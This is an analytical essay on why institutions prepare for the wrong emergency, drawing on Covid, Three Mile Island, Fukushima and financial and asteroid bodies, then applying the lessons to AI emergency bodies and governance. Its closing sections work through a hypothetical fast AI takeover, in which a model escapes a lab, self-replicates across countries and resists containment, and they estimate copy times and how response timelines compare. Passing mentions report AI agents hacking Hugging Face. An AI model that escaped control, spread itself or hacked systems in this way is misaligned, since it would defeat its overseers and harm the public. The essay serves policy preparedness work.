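An organization can have money, staff and regular exercises and still be unready for an emergency because it prepared for a different one. Before Covid-19, British officials planned for influenza. American nuclear regulators concentrated on large pipe breaks before the accident at Three Mile Island, which began with a small leak. The owner of the Fukushima plant protected it against a lower tsunami than the one that hit. Official inquiries into all three cases show how planners come to fixate on one scenario, and which preparations were useful anyway.

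### Britain's influenza plan

Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs Britain's official Covid inquiry, concluded in its first report, *Module 1* (2024), that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Britain's only pandemic strategy when Covid arrived was the Department of Health's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* (2011), which nobody had updated in eight years.

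Officials planned for an influenza virus that would make half the population ill and kill 2.5 percent of those who fell ill. For the 67 million people who lived in Britain in 2020, that means

67,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths.

The UK government aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks. Officials had no plan to prevent them because they assumed that a new virus would almost certainly spread whatever the government did. The government expected people who felt well to carry on as normal. In a passage released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), it said it did not plan to close borders, stop mass gatherings or restrict public transport "during any pandemic".

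The national risk assessment had a separate entry for new infectious diseases other than influenza, with a far smaller worst case:

| Year of assessment | Deaths in an influenza pandemic | Deaths from another new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Officials based the smaller figures on the SARS outbreak of 2003, which had not spread easily enough to become a pandemic. They had no scenario between the smaller and larger figures, which is where Covid fell, with more than 225,000 deaths in Britain by June 2023. A separate programme for diseases such as Ebola already used contact tracing and isolation, but its new centres for airborne infections had eight beds in total. The people who ran the programme worked separately from the influenza planners, and Hallett received no adequate explanation of why.

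Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid arrived, told the inquiry that the assumption about spread did much more damage than the choice of virus. He had an interest in blaming a doctrine he had inherited, but New Zealand's experience supports him. Its plan was also for influenza, yet the early stages were called "keep it out" and "stamp it out". New Zealand closed its border in March 2020 and eliminated the virus for long periods. Being a remote island country helped, and its officials still had to improvise much of the response, but they started from a plan that allowed for stopping the virus.

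### The exercises and the stockpiles

In February 2016, Exercise Alice tested England's response to MERS, a coronavirus that people catch from camels and sometimes pass to each other. The scenario began with three patients and grew to 50 cases with 650 contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled an outbreak the year before, and discussed using hotels for quarantine. They listed 12 actions, including a paper on South Korea and a comparison of compulsory quarantine with voluntary isolation. The Department of Health never assigned the actions to anyone, and officials finished neither the paper nor the comparison. The association that represents English local councils did not learn about the exercise until 2022.

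Exercise Cygnus, that October, was far larger. More than 950 people spent three days responding to an influenza pandemic already in its seventh week, so they had no chance to practise stopping it. They found that British plans could not cope with a severe pandemic, especially in hospitals and care homes. The exercise gave a useful warning about capacity but did not test the plan's main assumption.

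Ministers noticed part of the problem, and in February 2017 they asked for work on keeping non-essential workers at home, on different kinds of pandemic, and on more radical ways to control spread. Officials set up a board to improve readiness but left all three subjects out of its work plan. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, when much of the government was preparing to leave the European Union without a deal.

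The government's purchases followed the plan. By 2013 it had spent £424 million on the influenza drug Tamiflu, according to the National Audit Office, which checks public spending. Tamiflu does not work against coronaviruses. The stockpile of protective equipment contained masks and gloves but no gowns. Government advisers had recommended adding gowns in June 2019, but the government had not bought any when Covid arrived.

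### The 2019 rankings

In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security group, and Johns Hopkins University published the Global Health Security Index, which ranked 195 countries by how prepared they were for epidemics. Britain came second overall and first for rapid response. The table compares some of the rankings with rounded figures for recorded Covid deaths.

| Country | Rank in 2019 | Recorded deaths per million people by the end of 2021 |
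|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 2,500 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 2,200 |
| South Korea | 9 | 110 |
| New Zealand | 35 | 10 |
| Vietnam | 50 | 330 |

Hallett writes that the only thing Britain was prepared for was carrying out the 2011 strategy.

The table makes the index look worse than it is, because countries with older populations lose more people to Covid and countries that test little record fewer of their deaths. Ledesma and colleagues (2023), some of whom had worked on the index, adjusted for both and found that countries with higher scores generally did better, though the United States remained a clear exception. The index probably did measure real differences between countries, such as how strong their health systems were, but it was much worse at predicting which rich countries would use their systems well.

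### South Korea's rehearsal

In May 2015, a traveller returned to South Korea from the Middle East with MERS. The outbreak infected 186 people, mostly in hospitals, and killed 38. The government quarantined about 17,000 people. Afterwards, South Korea added isolation beds and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. New laws let health officials trace contacts through phone and bank card records, and let regulators provisionally approve tests in an emergency.

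On 17 December 2019, South Korean disease specialists rehearsed a scenario in which a family came back from China with an unexplained pneumonia. News of the outbreak in Wuhan broke two weeks later. South Korean officials met test manufacturers on 27 January and approved the first commercial Covid test on 4 February. Britain's public health agency had never planned to carry out mass testing. Its former head told the inquiry that the agency called a few hundred cases "large scale".

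South Korea's success against Covid owed a lot to having recently faced another coronavirus. The country does not seem to have been better prepared in general. It began vaccinating more than two months after Britain did. In October 2022, 159 people died in a crowd crush in Seoul, although callers had been warning the police for hours.

But experience with an earlier outbreak was not enough by itself. SARS killed 44 people in Canada in 2003, yet by the end of 2021 Canada had recorded about seven times as many Covid deaths per person as South Korea. South Korea's experience was more recent, and its government had responded with new laws, laboratories and hospital beds. Most of these measures would also help against other diseases, though contact tracing works less well for influenza, which passes from person to person faster.

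### The small leak at Three Mile Island

American regulators in the 1970s required nuclear plants to survive the sudden break of their largest cooling pipe. It seemed reasonable that a plant able to survive the worst leak could survive any smaller one. A large break leaves no time for people to act, so the emergency pumps start automatically.

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down, and a valve opened to relieve the pressure and then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. The emergency pumps started as designed, but the operators cut the flow because a gauge suggested that the system held too much water and they had learned in training to avoid filling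 it completely. About half the core melted, though little radiation escaped.

A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny reported that October that regulators had concentrated on large breaks, which machines must handle, and neglected slower accidents, in which people's decisions matter more. A government study had already found in 1975 that small leaks contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than large ones. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut the emergency flow, but the reactor was running at low power and the operators noticed the open valve in time. An engineer at the manufacturer then proposed new instructions for operators, but the instructions never reached Three Mile Island.

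The equipment meant for a large break would also have worked against the small leak. According to the commission, the accident would have been fairly minor if the operators had left the emergency pumps running. The harm came from training that did not fit the accident.

### The wave at Fukushima

The designers of the Fukushima Daiichi plant planned for a wave of about 3.1 metres, the height that a tsunami from Chile had reached nearby in 1960. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002. That year, government seismologists warned that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the ocean trench off Japan's north-eastern coast, including off Fukushima. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers used this warning to calculate that a wave could reach 15.7 metres. Managers asked a civil engineering society to study the question further and built no new defences.

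On 11 March 2011, a wave of about 14 metres flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which stood 10 metres above the sea, and disabled nearly all its backup generators, most of which were in basements. Regulators had told designers that they did not need to plan for a long loss of both mains and generator power, because they expected engineers to restore it soon. The staff therefore had no proper procedure for days without power, whatever the cause. In 2012, the Japanese parliament's commission called the accident "manmade" and found that both the company and its regulators had known of the danger.

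One precaution prompted by an earlier emergency did help. After an earthquake damaged the offices at another TEPCO plant in 2007, the company built an earthquake-resistant emergency building at Fukushima, with its own generator. It opened eight months before the tsunami, and staff ran the response from there.

### How fixation arises

Governments often base their next emergency plan on the most recent emergency. According to a notice from the EU's disease agency, ECDC, *First post-2009 national pandemic plan published in Europe* (2011), the British strategy may have been the first in Europe to draw on the influenza pandemic of 2009. That pandemic was mild, and Hallett thinks it gave British governments a false sense of security.

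Officials then keep to the plan because their budgets and posts are tied to it. British officials served on a Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Programme Board, a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board and a Scientific Pandemic Influenza Group on Modelling. A member of such a board has little reason to study another disease and no budget for it. David Cameron, prime minister from 2010 to 2016, told the inquiry that "so much time was spent on a pandemic influenza", The Independent reported.

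An exercise can strengthen planners' fixation on one kind of emergency if its designers take the scenario from the existing plan, as the designers of Exercise Cygnus did. Participants learn how well they can carry out the plan, and may become more confident that it is the right one.

Narrow expertise also contributed to planning for the wrong emergency. British ministers heard mainly from medical scientists, and the Treasury made no plan for a population that had to stay at home for months. George Osborne, a former finance minister, said that as far as he knew no Western treasury had made one. In Japan, an engineering committee set the method for estimating tsunamis at nuclear plants, and many of its members worked for electricity companies.

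Fixation can also begin with a sound judgement. Experts across the Western world thought influenza was the most likely cause of a severe pandemic, and it probably still is. The mistake was to prepare for it as if it were the only possible cause. Hallett recommends giving less weight to likelihood. This is right for deciding whether to consider a scenario at all, but less helpful for dividing a budget, because a planner who ignores likelihood has no way to choose among hundreds of terrible but improbable events.

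### What influenza planning was good for

Much of the work on influenza helped against Covid. The World Health Organization has coordinated a network of influenza laboratories since 1952, and many of them began testing for the new virus in early 2020. The American company Pfizer and the German company BioNTech had been working together since 2018 on an influenza vaccine made with messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. In March 2020 they agreed to develop a Covid vaccine together, and Britain approved it that December.

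British researchers had also prepared "hibernated" studies, with methods and approvals agreed in advance, which they could start when an outbreak came. One began collecting data on Covid patients within weeks. Hancock told the inquiry that work on medicine supplies, done to prepare for leaving the European Union, kept hospitals from running out of drugs at the peak of the pandemic.

As at Three Mile Island, the equipment and skills proved more useful than the instructions. A laboratory can start testing for a different virus within weeks, but a plan to let a virus spread is useless to a government that decides to stop it. This is encouraging for advocates of early preparation, because equipment and skills are the expensive part of an institution, and they may still be useful if planners prepare for the wrong emergency.

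### Four remedies and their record

Before 1979, operators at American nuclear plants had to identify an accident before they could find the instructions for it. Regulators afterwards made companies write procedures based on the condition of the reactor. Operators check a short list of functions, such as stopping the chain reaction and cooling the core, and restore any that are failing, even if they don't yet know the cause. No American commercial reactor has melted down since, although better training and equipment also helped. After Fukushima, American plants added portable pumps and generators for any long loss of power. Christopher Wormald, the most senior civil servant in Britain's health department during the pandemic, drew a similar lesson. He told the inquiry in 2023 that the department had relied too much on plans and had begun to think in terms of "flexible capabilities".

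Planning by function can take fewer resources than writing a plan for every scenario, because one testing system serves many diseases. This addresses the usual objection, which is that preparing for more scenarios takes too many resources. Katharine Hammond, who ran the British government's emergency planning unit, said that it did not have the capacity to work through several pandemic scenarios.

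South Korea's December 2019 rehearsal is the best evidence for varied exercises. Exercise Alice is a warning, because it rehearsed for nearly the right virus and raised the right questions but changed very little. Hallett recommends a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with findings published within three months and an action plan within six. The deadlines for acting on the results probably matter more than the variety of the exercises.

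Hallett wants outside "red teams" to look for weaknesses in official plans and advice. Outsiders can probably find them, since seismologists warned about Fukushima and the 1975 study identified the danger of small leaks. But the people responsible were free to disregard those warnings. A red team needs the right to a written answer from someone senior, and perhaps the right to publish its criticism if it doesn't get one.

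Patrick Vallance, the British government's former chief scientific adviser, proposed giving critical plans an expiry date, after which officials must review them thoroughly. Officials had discussed a "refresh" of the 2011 strategy in 2018 and 2019 but did not complete one, and they had only minor changes in mind. TEPCO revised its wave estimate in 2009, but it kept the same method and added only 40 centimetres. An expiry date therefore helps only if reviewers have to defend the plan's main assumptions again, and there is little direct evidence that expiry dates work.

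### An AI body that expects one escaped model

Suppose several governments set up an AI emergency centre after an incident like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face. The centre hires machine-learning engineers and security specialists, and its budget is for responding to loss of control. In every exercise, a model escapes from a laboratory, its developer identifies it, and governments shut down the servers it is using. The first question on the duty officer's form is which model has escaped.

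*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) describes a very different crisis, in which the main AI providers fail at the same time and take down banks, hospitals and food distribution. No model has escaped, so the duty officer cannot answer the first question on the form. A fast shutdown, the response the centre has practised most, would make matters worse by removing the systems that still worked. Hospitals would need help to run without AI, but nobody at the centre would have experience of working in a hospital.

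The centre could also anticipate the emergency correctly but make a wrong assumption about it, as Britain did about the spread of a virus. If planners believed that nobody could stop a model once it had copied itself, they would prepare only to repair the damage and never practise finding the first few copies, when there might still be time to stop it.

A centre that planned by function would practise working out what was happening, warning other governments, limiting the damage and keeping essential services running. The emergencies in its exercises would have different causes, which participants would not know beforehand. People from hospitals, power companies and central banks would write some of the scenarios. The centre's plans should probably expire after a year, not three, because AI models change much faster than influenza does.

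Some of the four coordination mechanisms are more likely than others to be too narrowly designed for the emergency their planners expected. Officials can use a crisis line to discuss an emergency that nobody foresaw, if the rules allow free text as well as forms. A shared testing body is more vulnerable, because testers measure the abilities they have chosen to look for. Verification tools are narrower still. A sensor that detects hidden training would be little help when a legally trained model fails.

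Some specialisation is still worth having. South Korea did well partly because its officials had practised for an emergency very similar to the one that came, and a centre that treated every danger as equally likely would lose that advantage. A centre could keep a specialist team for escaped models, as long as people outside the team wrote its exercises and the rest of the staff prepared for other emergencies.

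## Institutions built before a crisis compared with those built after one

Governments often build an institution after one emergency and before the next, as South Korea did with its disease laboratories. Advising governments to build institutions early achieves little if they act only after disasters. The table compares mechanisms from the earlier cases with three from finance and astronomy.

| Mechanism | What prompted it | Time from proposal to operation | First major test | Result |
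|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline | Cuban Missile Crisis | 9 months | Six-Day War, 1967 | Explained American aircraft movements to Moscow |
| Nuclear accident convention | Chernobyl | 6 months | Fukushima, 2011 | Prompt first notice, poor detail |
| Revised health regulations | SARS | 4 years after SARS | Influenza, 2009 | First declared emergency; slow information on Covid later |
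| British influenza strategy | Influenza, 2009 | 2 years | Covid, 2020 | Planned for the wrong disease |
| South Korean laboratories and tracing laws | MERS, 2015 | Under 5 years | Covid, 2020 | Early mass testing, few deaths |
| Financial Stability Forum | Asian financial crisis, 1997–98 | Under a year | Financial crisis, 2007 | Members did not act on known weaknesses |
| Dollar swap lines | Frozen money markets, 2007 | 4 months | The same crisis | Lent about $580 billion at the peak |
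| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | No single event | 6 years | Missile notices from 1988 | Still working |
| Test ban monitoring | No single event | 19 years | North Korean test, 2006 | Detected it |
| Asteroid warning networks | No single event | 15 years | Asteroid 2024 YR4, 2025 | Warned all UN members |
| AI testing network | No disaster | 6 months | None | Common methods, but no decisions based on them |
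| US–China AI channel | Alarm at new models | Apparently not yet running | None | None yet |

The mechanisms that followed an emergency began operating within months or a few years. Of the five that did not follow one, three took 6, 15 and 19 years to begin operating. Part of the gap arose because a legal text takes less time to produce than a network of seismic stations. Some of the fast projects also had a head start. The nuclear convention's drafters already had the 1985 guidelines, and WHO's members had asked for new health regulations in 1995, eight years before SARS made the work urgent.

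Acting quickly after a crisis did not guarantee a good result. The Financial Stability Forum and the British influenza strategy both came soon after an emergency and worked poorly in the next one.

### Three cases from finance and astronomy

After the Asian financial crisis, the G7 group of rich countries asked Hans Tietmeyer, the head of Germany's central bank, how financial regulators could cooperate better. On his advice, they created the Financial Stability Forum on 22 February 1999. It held its first meeting that April, according to the Financial Stability Board's *FSF Establishes Working Groups*.

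The Forum was busy at first and drew up a list of offshore financial centres graded by the strength of their regulation. It then took a more low-key role and published no more working group reports on particular subjects before the crisis of 2007 (Helleiner, 2010). Between 2000 and 2007 its members did discuss the right dangers, including complicated securitisations (bundles of loans sold on to investors) and the difficulty of winding up very large banks. Svein Andresen, its secretary general, later said that it had "failed miserably" to deal with these known weaknesses (*FSB's predecessor 'failed miserably' ahead of crisis*).

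In April 2009, leaders of the G20, a larger group that includes China and India, replaced the Forum with the Financial Stability Board. The new body had a stronger mandate and more members, according to *The Financial Stability Board*, and Andresen ran it too. The crisis led governments to give an existing group of officials some of the authority they had lacked. As the Forum's example shows, regular meetings on AI between well-informed people may change nothing.

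Swap lines are much better evidence for improvisation. A European bank that has borrowed dollars may suddenly be unable to renew the loan, and the European Central Bank cannot print dollars. Under a swap line, the European Central Bank gets dollars from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, in exchange for euros. The two later reverse the exchange at the same rate.

The Federal Reserve opened its first swap lines in 1962 and had closed nearly all of them by the end of 1998. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it arranged a new one with the European Central Bank in two days. In 2007, it took about four months to arrange new lines after money markets froze in August. Six central banks, including the Federal Reserve, made their lines permanent in 2013. During the market panic of March 2020, these six banks made borrowing through the lines cheaper over a weekend, and the Federal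 Reserve reopened temporary lines with nine other central banks a few days later.

The permanent lines saved time, but governments without them still managed because their central banks already had the necessary legal powers, accounts with one another and staff who talked often, and because the countries were mostly allies. Rival governments creating an AI body during an emergency would have few of these advantages.

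The asteroid networks took far longer. *Near-Earth Objects*, a page by the UN's space office (UNOOSA), dates the first international conference on the subject to 1995. A second conference called for better coordination in 1999, an expert team began work in 2001, and the two networks started in 2014. In February 2013, during the session at which a UN subcommittee approved the plans, a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people. The experts had already written their recommendations, but the explosion probably made them harder to oppose.

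A telescope in Chile first reported 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. By 29 January, astronomers put the chance that it would hit Earth in December 2032 at 1.3 percent. The agreed threshold for a warning is 1 percent for an object more than 10 metres wide, and this one was probably 40 to 90 metres wide. The International Asteroid Warning Network therefore issued a warning, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), and the UN office told every member state. Kofler writes in *Near Earth Asteroids* that a second group, representing space agencies, considered whether to plan a mission to deflect the asteroid and decided that it was too early.

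The estimate rose to 3.1 percent on 18 February and fell to 0.004 percent five days later, according to IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025). Such a rise and fall is normal. As astronomers narrow down an asteroid's path, the zone of its possible positions shrinks. Earth at first takes up a larger share of that zone, then usually falls outside it.

Governments had accepted the 1 percent threshold years earlier, so nobody had to argue in January about whether 1.3 percent justified a warning. IAWN (2025) also had a 10 percent threshold for planning on the ground. AI has no comparable threshold. Asteroids are also an easy subject for cooperation, because no company owns them and no government gains by hiding one.

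### The argument that agreement needs a crisis

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a March 2026 paper from the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson and colleagues consider binding international agreement on AI close to impossible at present. The United States has little reason to restrict its own companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and China cannot accept inspections that expose model weights. Smaller countries want access to the technology more than they want rules for it. International bodies have few powers, and public budgets are tiny compared with the industry's. Britain gave its AI institute £100 million for its first two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than major private laboratories spend in a week.

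A serious crisis could change this by making inaction more costly than agreement. But the opportunity would be short, and governments in a hurry mostly use the institutions and legal powers they already have. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want states to prepare now for the negotiations that would follow. They name four factors that affect whether a crisis leads to lasting rules:

- Framing, or whether leaders see a threat to everyone or one company's mistake.
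- Legitimate authority, meaning that someone whom others accept can make quick decisions.
- Existing pathways, such as laws, forums and emergency procedures that can turn decisions into action.
- Aligned incentives, so that governments and companies still support the rules once the fear has passed.

All four were present in the financial crisis of 2007–08. Banks failed in many large economies at once, regulators understood how the trouble spread, and central banks and the G20 were available to respond. Regulators then set new rules on how much capital banks must hold.

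WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, had a more limited effect on institutions. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. An independent researcher stopped it on the first evening by registering a web address. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but few international rules followed because no institution had jurisdiction.

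Covid was a large enough crisis to force cooperation, yet it led to little of it. Governments disputed the virus's origin, many people distrusted the experts, and the WHO was too weak to coordinate a response.

The main proposal is to draft treaties in advance. States would agree on the core obligations, the wording and an outline of enforcement. The rest would be modular, so negotiators could choose the parts that fitted the crisis. Existing bodies would do the monitoring where possible. Crossing a pre-agreed red line would trigger particular duties, such as reporting threats when someone uses AI to design a biological weapon. States could postpone questions of sovereignty and how to divide costs until they approved the treaty.

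The nuclear accident convention supports this idea, since its drafters had a text to start from. Wilkinson and colleagues' own example, the 2016 Kigali Amendment, is less convincing. The amendment cuts the use of hydrofluorocarbons, gases that warm the climate. A draft was ready years before governments agreed to it, but they agreed through ordinary negotiation, without a crisis. Disputes over sovereignty are also a large part of why governments have no treaty now, and a draft that postpones them would leave governments to settle the hardest questions during a crisis.

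### How strong the evidence is

Three crises are a small sample. Wilkinson and colleagues chose them for their variety and do not call the study comprehensive. They also seem to have derived the four factors partly from these cases, so the same cases cannot be used to test those factors. A proper test would need crises that other researchers had picked without knowing the outcomes.

Failed institutions are easy to leave out of any sample, including the table above. In June 2000, presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would share early warnings of missile launches. Such a centre might have prevented a scare like the one over the Norwegian rocket in 1995. The two governments disagreed over taxes and liability, and the centre never opened. Few people remember it, while the hotline is famous, so a list of well-known institutions will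 make early building look more successful than it is.

Crises can also produce bad rules. After 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council greatly expanded a list of suspected supporters of terrorism whose money governments had to freeze. People on the list could not appeal to an independent body. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the measure that froze the assets of one of them, the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi, because it violated his basic rights. The Security Council created an ombudsperson the following year. An AI treaty written in the alarm after a crisis might give governments powers over chips or software that they would be slow to give up.

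Governments sometimes agree on international rules without a disaster. The United States and Russia accepted binding limits on their long-range nuclear weapons in New START after relations between them had improved. The end of the Cold War also let governments agree on the text of the test ban treaty, though that treaty is still not in force. Wilkinson and colleagues may still be right that international rules rarely come from foresight alone, but a change in political relations, like a crisis, can lead governments to act. The evidence better supports their narrower claim that when a crisis comes, governments often give more power to an existing body or adopt a text that is already written.

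### Building now or waiting

A calculation with invented figures helps show what the choice depends on. Suppose several governments are considering a joint AI emergency body and planning ten years ahead.

- The body costs £50 million a year, the rate at which Britain first funded its AI institute, or £500 million in total.
- The chance of a crisis is 3 percent each year, and the governments plan for only one.
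- The lead time is three years.
- The crisis does £100 billion of harm, more than ten times the estimated worldwide cost of WannaCry.
- A prepared body averts 6 percent of that harm, and an improvised response averts 1 percent. Preparation is therefore worth an extra 5 percent, or £5 billion.

The body is useful only if the crisis comes in years four to ten. The chance of this is the chance of three quiet years minus the chance of ten:

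0.97³ − 0.97¹⁰ = 0.9127 − 0.7374 ≈ 0.175.

Multiplying by £5 billion gives an expected benefit of about £880 million, well above the cost. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Expected benefit | Build now? |
|---|---|---|
| None | £880 million | Yes |
| Chance of a crisis is 1 percent a year | £330 million | No |
| Lead time is seven years | £350 million | No |
| Improvised response averts 4 percent | £350 million | No |
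| Crisis does £10 billion of harm | £90 million | No |
| Crisis does £1 trillion of harm | £8.8 billion | Yes |

Governments that waited would probably have to pay for a coordinating body after the crisis. This adds about £60 million to the expected cost of waiting, which is not enough to change any of the answers.

Whether to build institutions before a crisis depends most on how much harm one expects. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe to cost trillions will favour building almost anything that might help a little, while someone who expects another WannaCry will want to wait.

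A long lead time leaves fewer years in which the body can help, although advocates treat it as a reason to start early. With a thirty-year plan, building the body would be worthwhile even if the lead time were seven years, because the expected benefit would be about £2 billion and the cost £1.5 billion. But AI is changing so quickly that a body designed today might need rebuilding several times over those thirty years.

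The most useful figure for choosing among mechanisms is how much better a prepared response would be than an improvised one. The difference is probably small for a basic crisis line and large for verification tools.

### Alarm without a disaster

Governments acted on AI in 2026 although no catastrophe had happened. Mythos had already changed attitudes in Washington, and the agreement with Beijing followed in September. Two larger proposals came in November.

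On 23 November, at the end of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted states to develop it within a year and to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. His term ends in December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

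A week later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Britain will seek agreement on it during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
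3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham acted on a warning from the UK AI Security Institute that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He also feared that AI might soon improve itself without human direction.

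It is hard to say how much of the response came from foresight, because the year also brought some harm. Burnham spoke days after a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry, and said its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July. These shocks were much smaller than Chernobyl or the financial crisis.

This path has so far produced more promises than obligations. The Paris Call had grown to 18 heads of state or government by the Bridgetown summit, according to President Macron, but it still set no deadlines. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reported that President Trump gathered leading AI executives in September to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation. Britain has put international agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's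 *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks fail, it could end up with neither an international agreement nor a law of its own.

Alex Krasodomski, who co-wrote the March paper, now argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that Britain can use its presidency to lead on global guardrails, but needs the support of the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, and neither signed the Paris Call in November. It would be a real advance if they accepted even a modest version of the Compact with a deadline for reporting incidents and a named contact in each government.

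Alarm may fade as quickly as the urgency after a disaster, but new models appear every few months, and some will probably frighten governments again. Each scare could give officials another chance to finish a draft or staff a channel, if they keep working on it between scares.

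## Whether these mechanisms could act during a fast AI takeover

A fast takeover would be over within hours to months, so governments would have to respond with the staff, links and agreements they already had. Past emergencies give some idea of how long their response would take.

### Five tasks

Suppose an AI system escapes from a laboratory in California, copies itself to rented servers in a dozen countries and starts taking over factories and power grids. Governments would have to:

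1. detect that something is wrong;
2. confirm that an AI system is responsible and that no government is directing it;
3. warn the countries where it is running or could spread;
4. contain it together, since copies that survive in one country can return to the others;
5. reassure each other that their countermeasures are not attacks.

Reassuring other countries matters because efforts to contain an AI can look like acts of war. A government might break into servers abroad, cut data cables or take its military networks offline. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) mentions a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which a nuclear explosion can produce, as a possible way to shut down infrastructure. Another country's radar crews would have good reason to mistake that for the start of a nuclear war.

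A crisis line helps governments warn and reassure each other. Shared testing could help investigators recognise a model by its behaviour, and verification equipment might detect forbidden work in a declared data centre. But none of the four mechanisms can switch off a server, so containment depends on cloud companies and network operators, and on governments having the legal power to give them orders.

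### How long a response takes

The table divides a response into six steps and gives each a quick and a slow time from real events.

| Step | Quick example | Time | Slow example | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Controllers hear hijackers on the radio, 11 September 2001 | 10 minutes | Hackers hide in SolarWinds software updates, 2020 | 260 days |
| Confirm | A second plane hits the World Trade Center | 40 minutes | FBI blames North Korea for hacking Sony Pictures, 2014 | 25 days |
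| Get permission to disclose | White House prepares its hotline message about the USS *Liberty*, 1967 | 90 minutes | Moscow admits the Chernobyl accident after its commission arrives, 1986 | 2 days |
| Transmit | The *Liberty* message reaches Moscow | 10 minutes | Notice required for a call on the US–China defence line | 2 days |
| Decide | Kosygin replies | 60 minutes | WHO declares an emergency over Covid after its experts first split, 2020 | 7 days |
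| Act | Controllers clear American airspace, 2001 | 150 minutes | Companies repair computers after a faulty CrowdStrike update, 2024 | 10 days |

The quick times add up to

10 + 40 + 90 + 10 + 60 + 150 = 360 minutes, or six hours.

The slow times add up to 306 days, of which 46 come after detection. Whether either response would be in time depends on how long the takeover lasts:

| Length of takeover | Quick response (6 hours) | Slow response, immediate detection (46 days) | Slow response throughout (306 days) |
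|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | Finishes halfway through | Too late | Too late |
| 3 weeks | Almost 3 weeks to spare | 25 days too late | Too late |
| 6 months | Almost 6 months to spare | More than 4 months to spare | 4 months too late |

Six hours is optimistic. It combines the best times from two emergencies, and in 2001 the pilots obeyed the order to land, whereas an AI system trying to take over would resist. But some steps can overlap. A government can start disconnecting servers at home while still deciding what to tell other countries.

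Some software spreads much faster than these mechanisms could act. In January 2003, the Slammer worm infected about 90 percent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. But Slammer was only 376 bytes long. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 2.2 hours, and the receiving computers would need specialised chips to run it. The fastest links between data centres would cut the copying time to minutes. Still, a takeover within hours is easiest to imagine if the system was already running in many places before anyone noticed, which makes detection the most important step.

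### Who did it?

Confirmation is the longest of the slow steps after detection, and exercises at RAND, an American research organisation, showed why it matters. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions in which groups of 11 to 14 people, including current and former officials, played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

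The players wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China had attacked, but to work with China at once to lock down networks if the culprit was a rogue AI. They thought doing both would be very hard, so a week of uncertainty about the culprit could leave the two governments preparing to fight each other while the AI spread. The one-week gap was part of the script, not an estimate of how long attribution would take.

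Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. A government can take these measures first, without waiting for confirmation, which would save up to 25 of the 46 days in the slow example above.

Even so, players in all four sessions thought the United States had little ability to shut down selected systems. They wanted a detailed plan before any crisis and secure communications that would survive a large cyberattack.

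### Two approaches to loss of control

A separate RAND study of government and company preparedness, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Companies' safety frameworks also differ on when to escalate a problem. The study recommends a shared definition of loss of control, tracking of computing resources, regular exercises, containment measures that companies can use quickly, and better international coordination.

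Somani and colleagues concede that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. Ordinary security tools such as firewalls may also not be enough.

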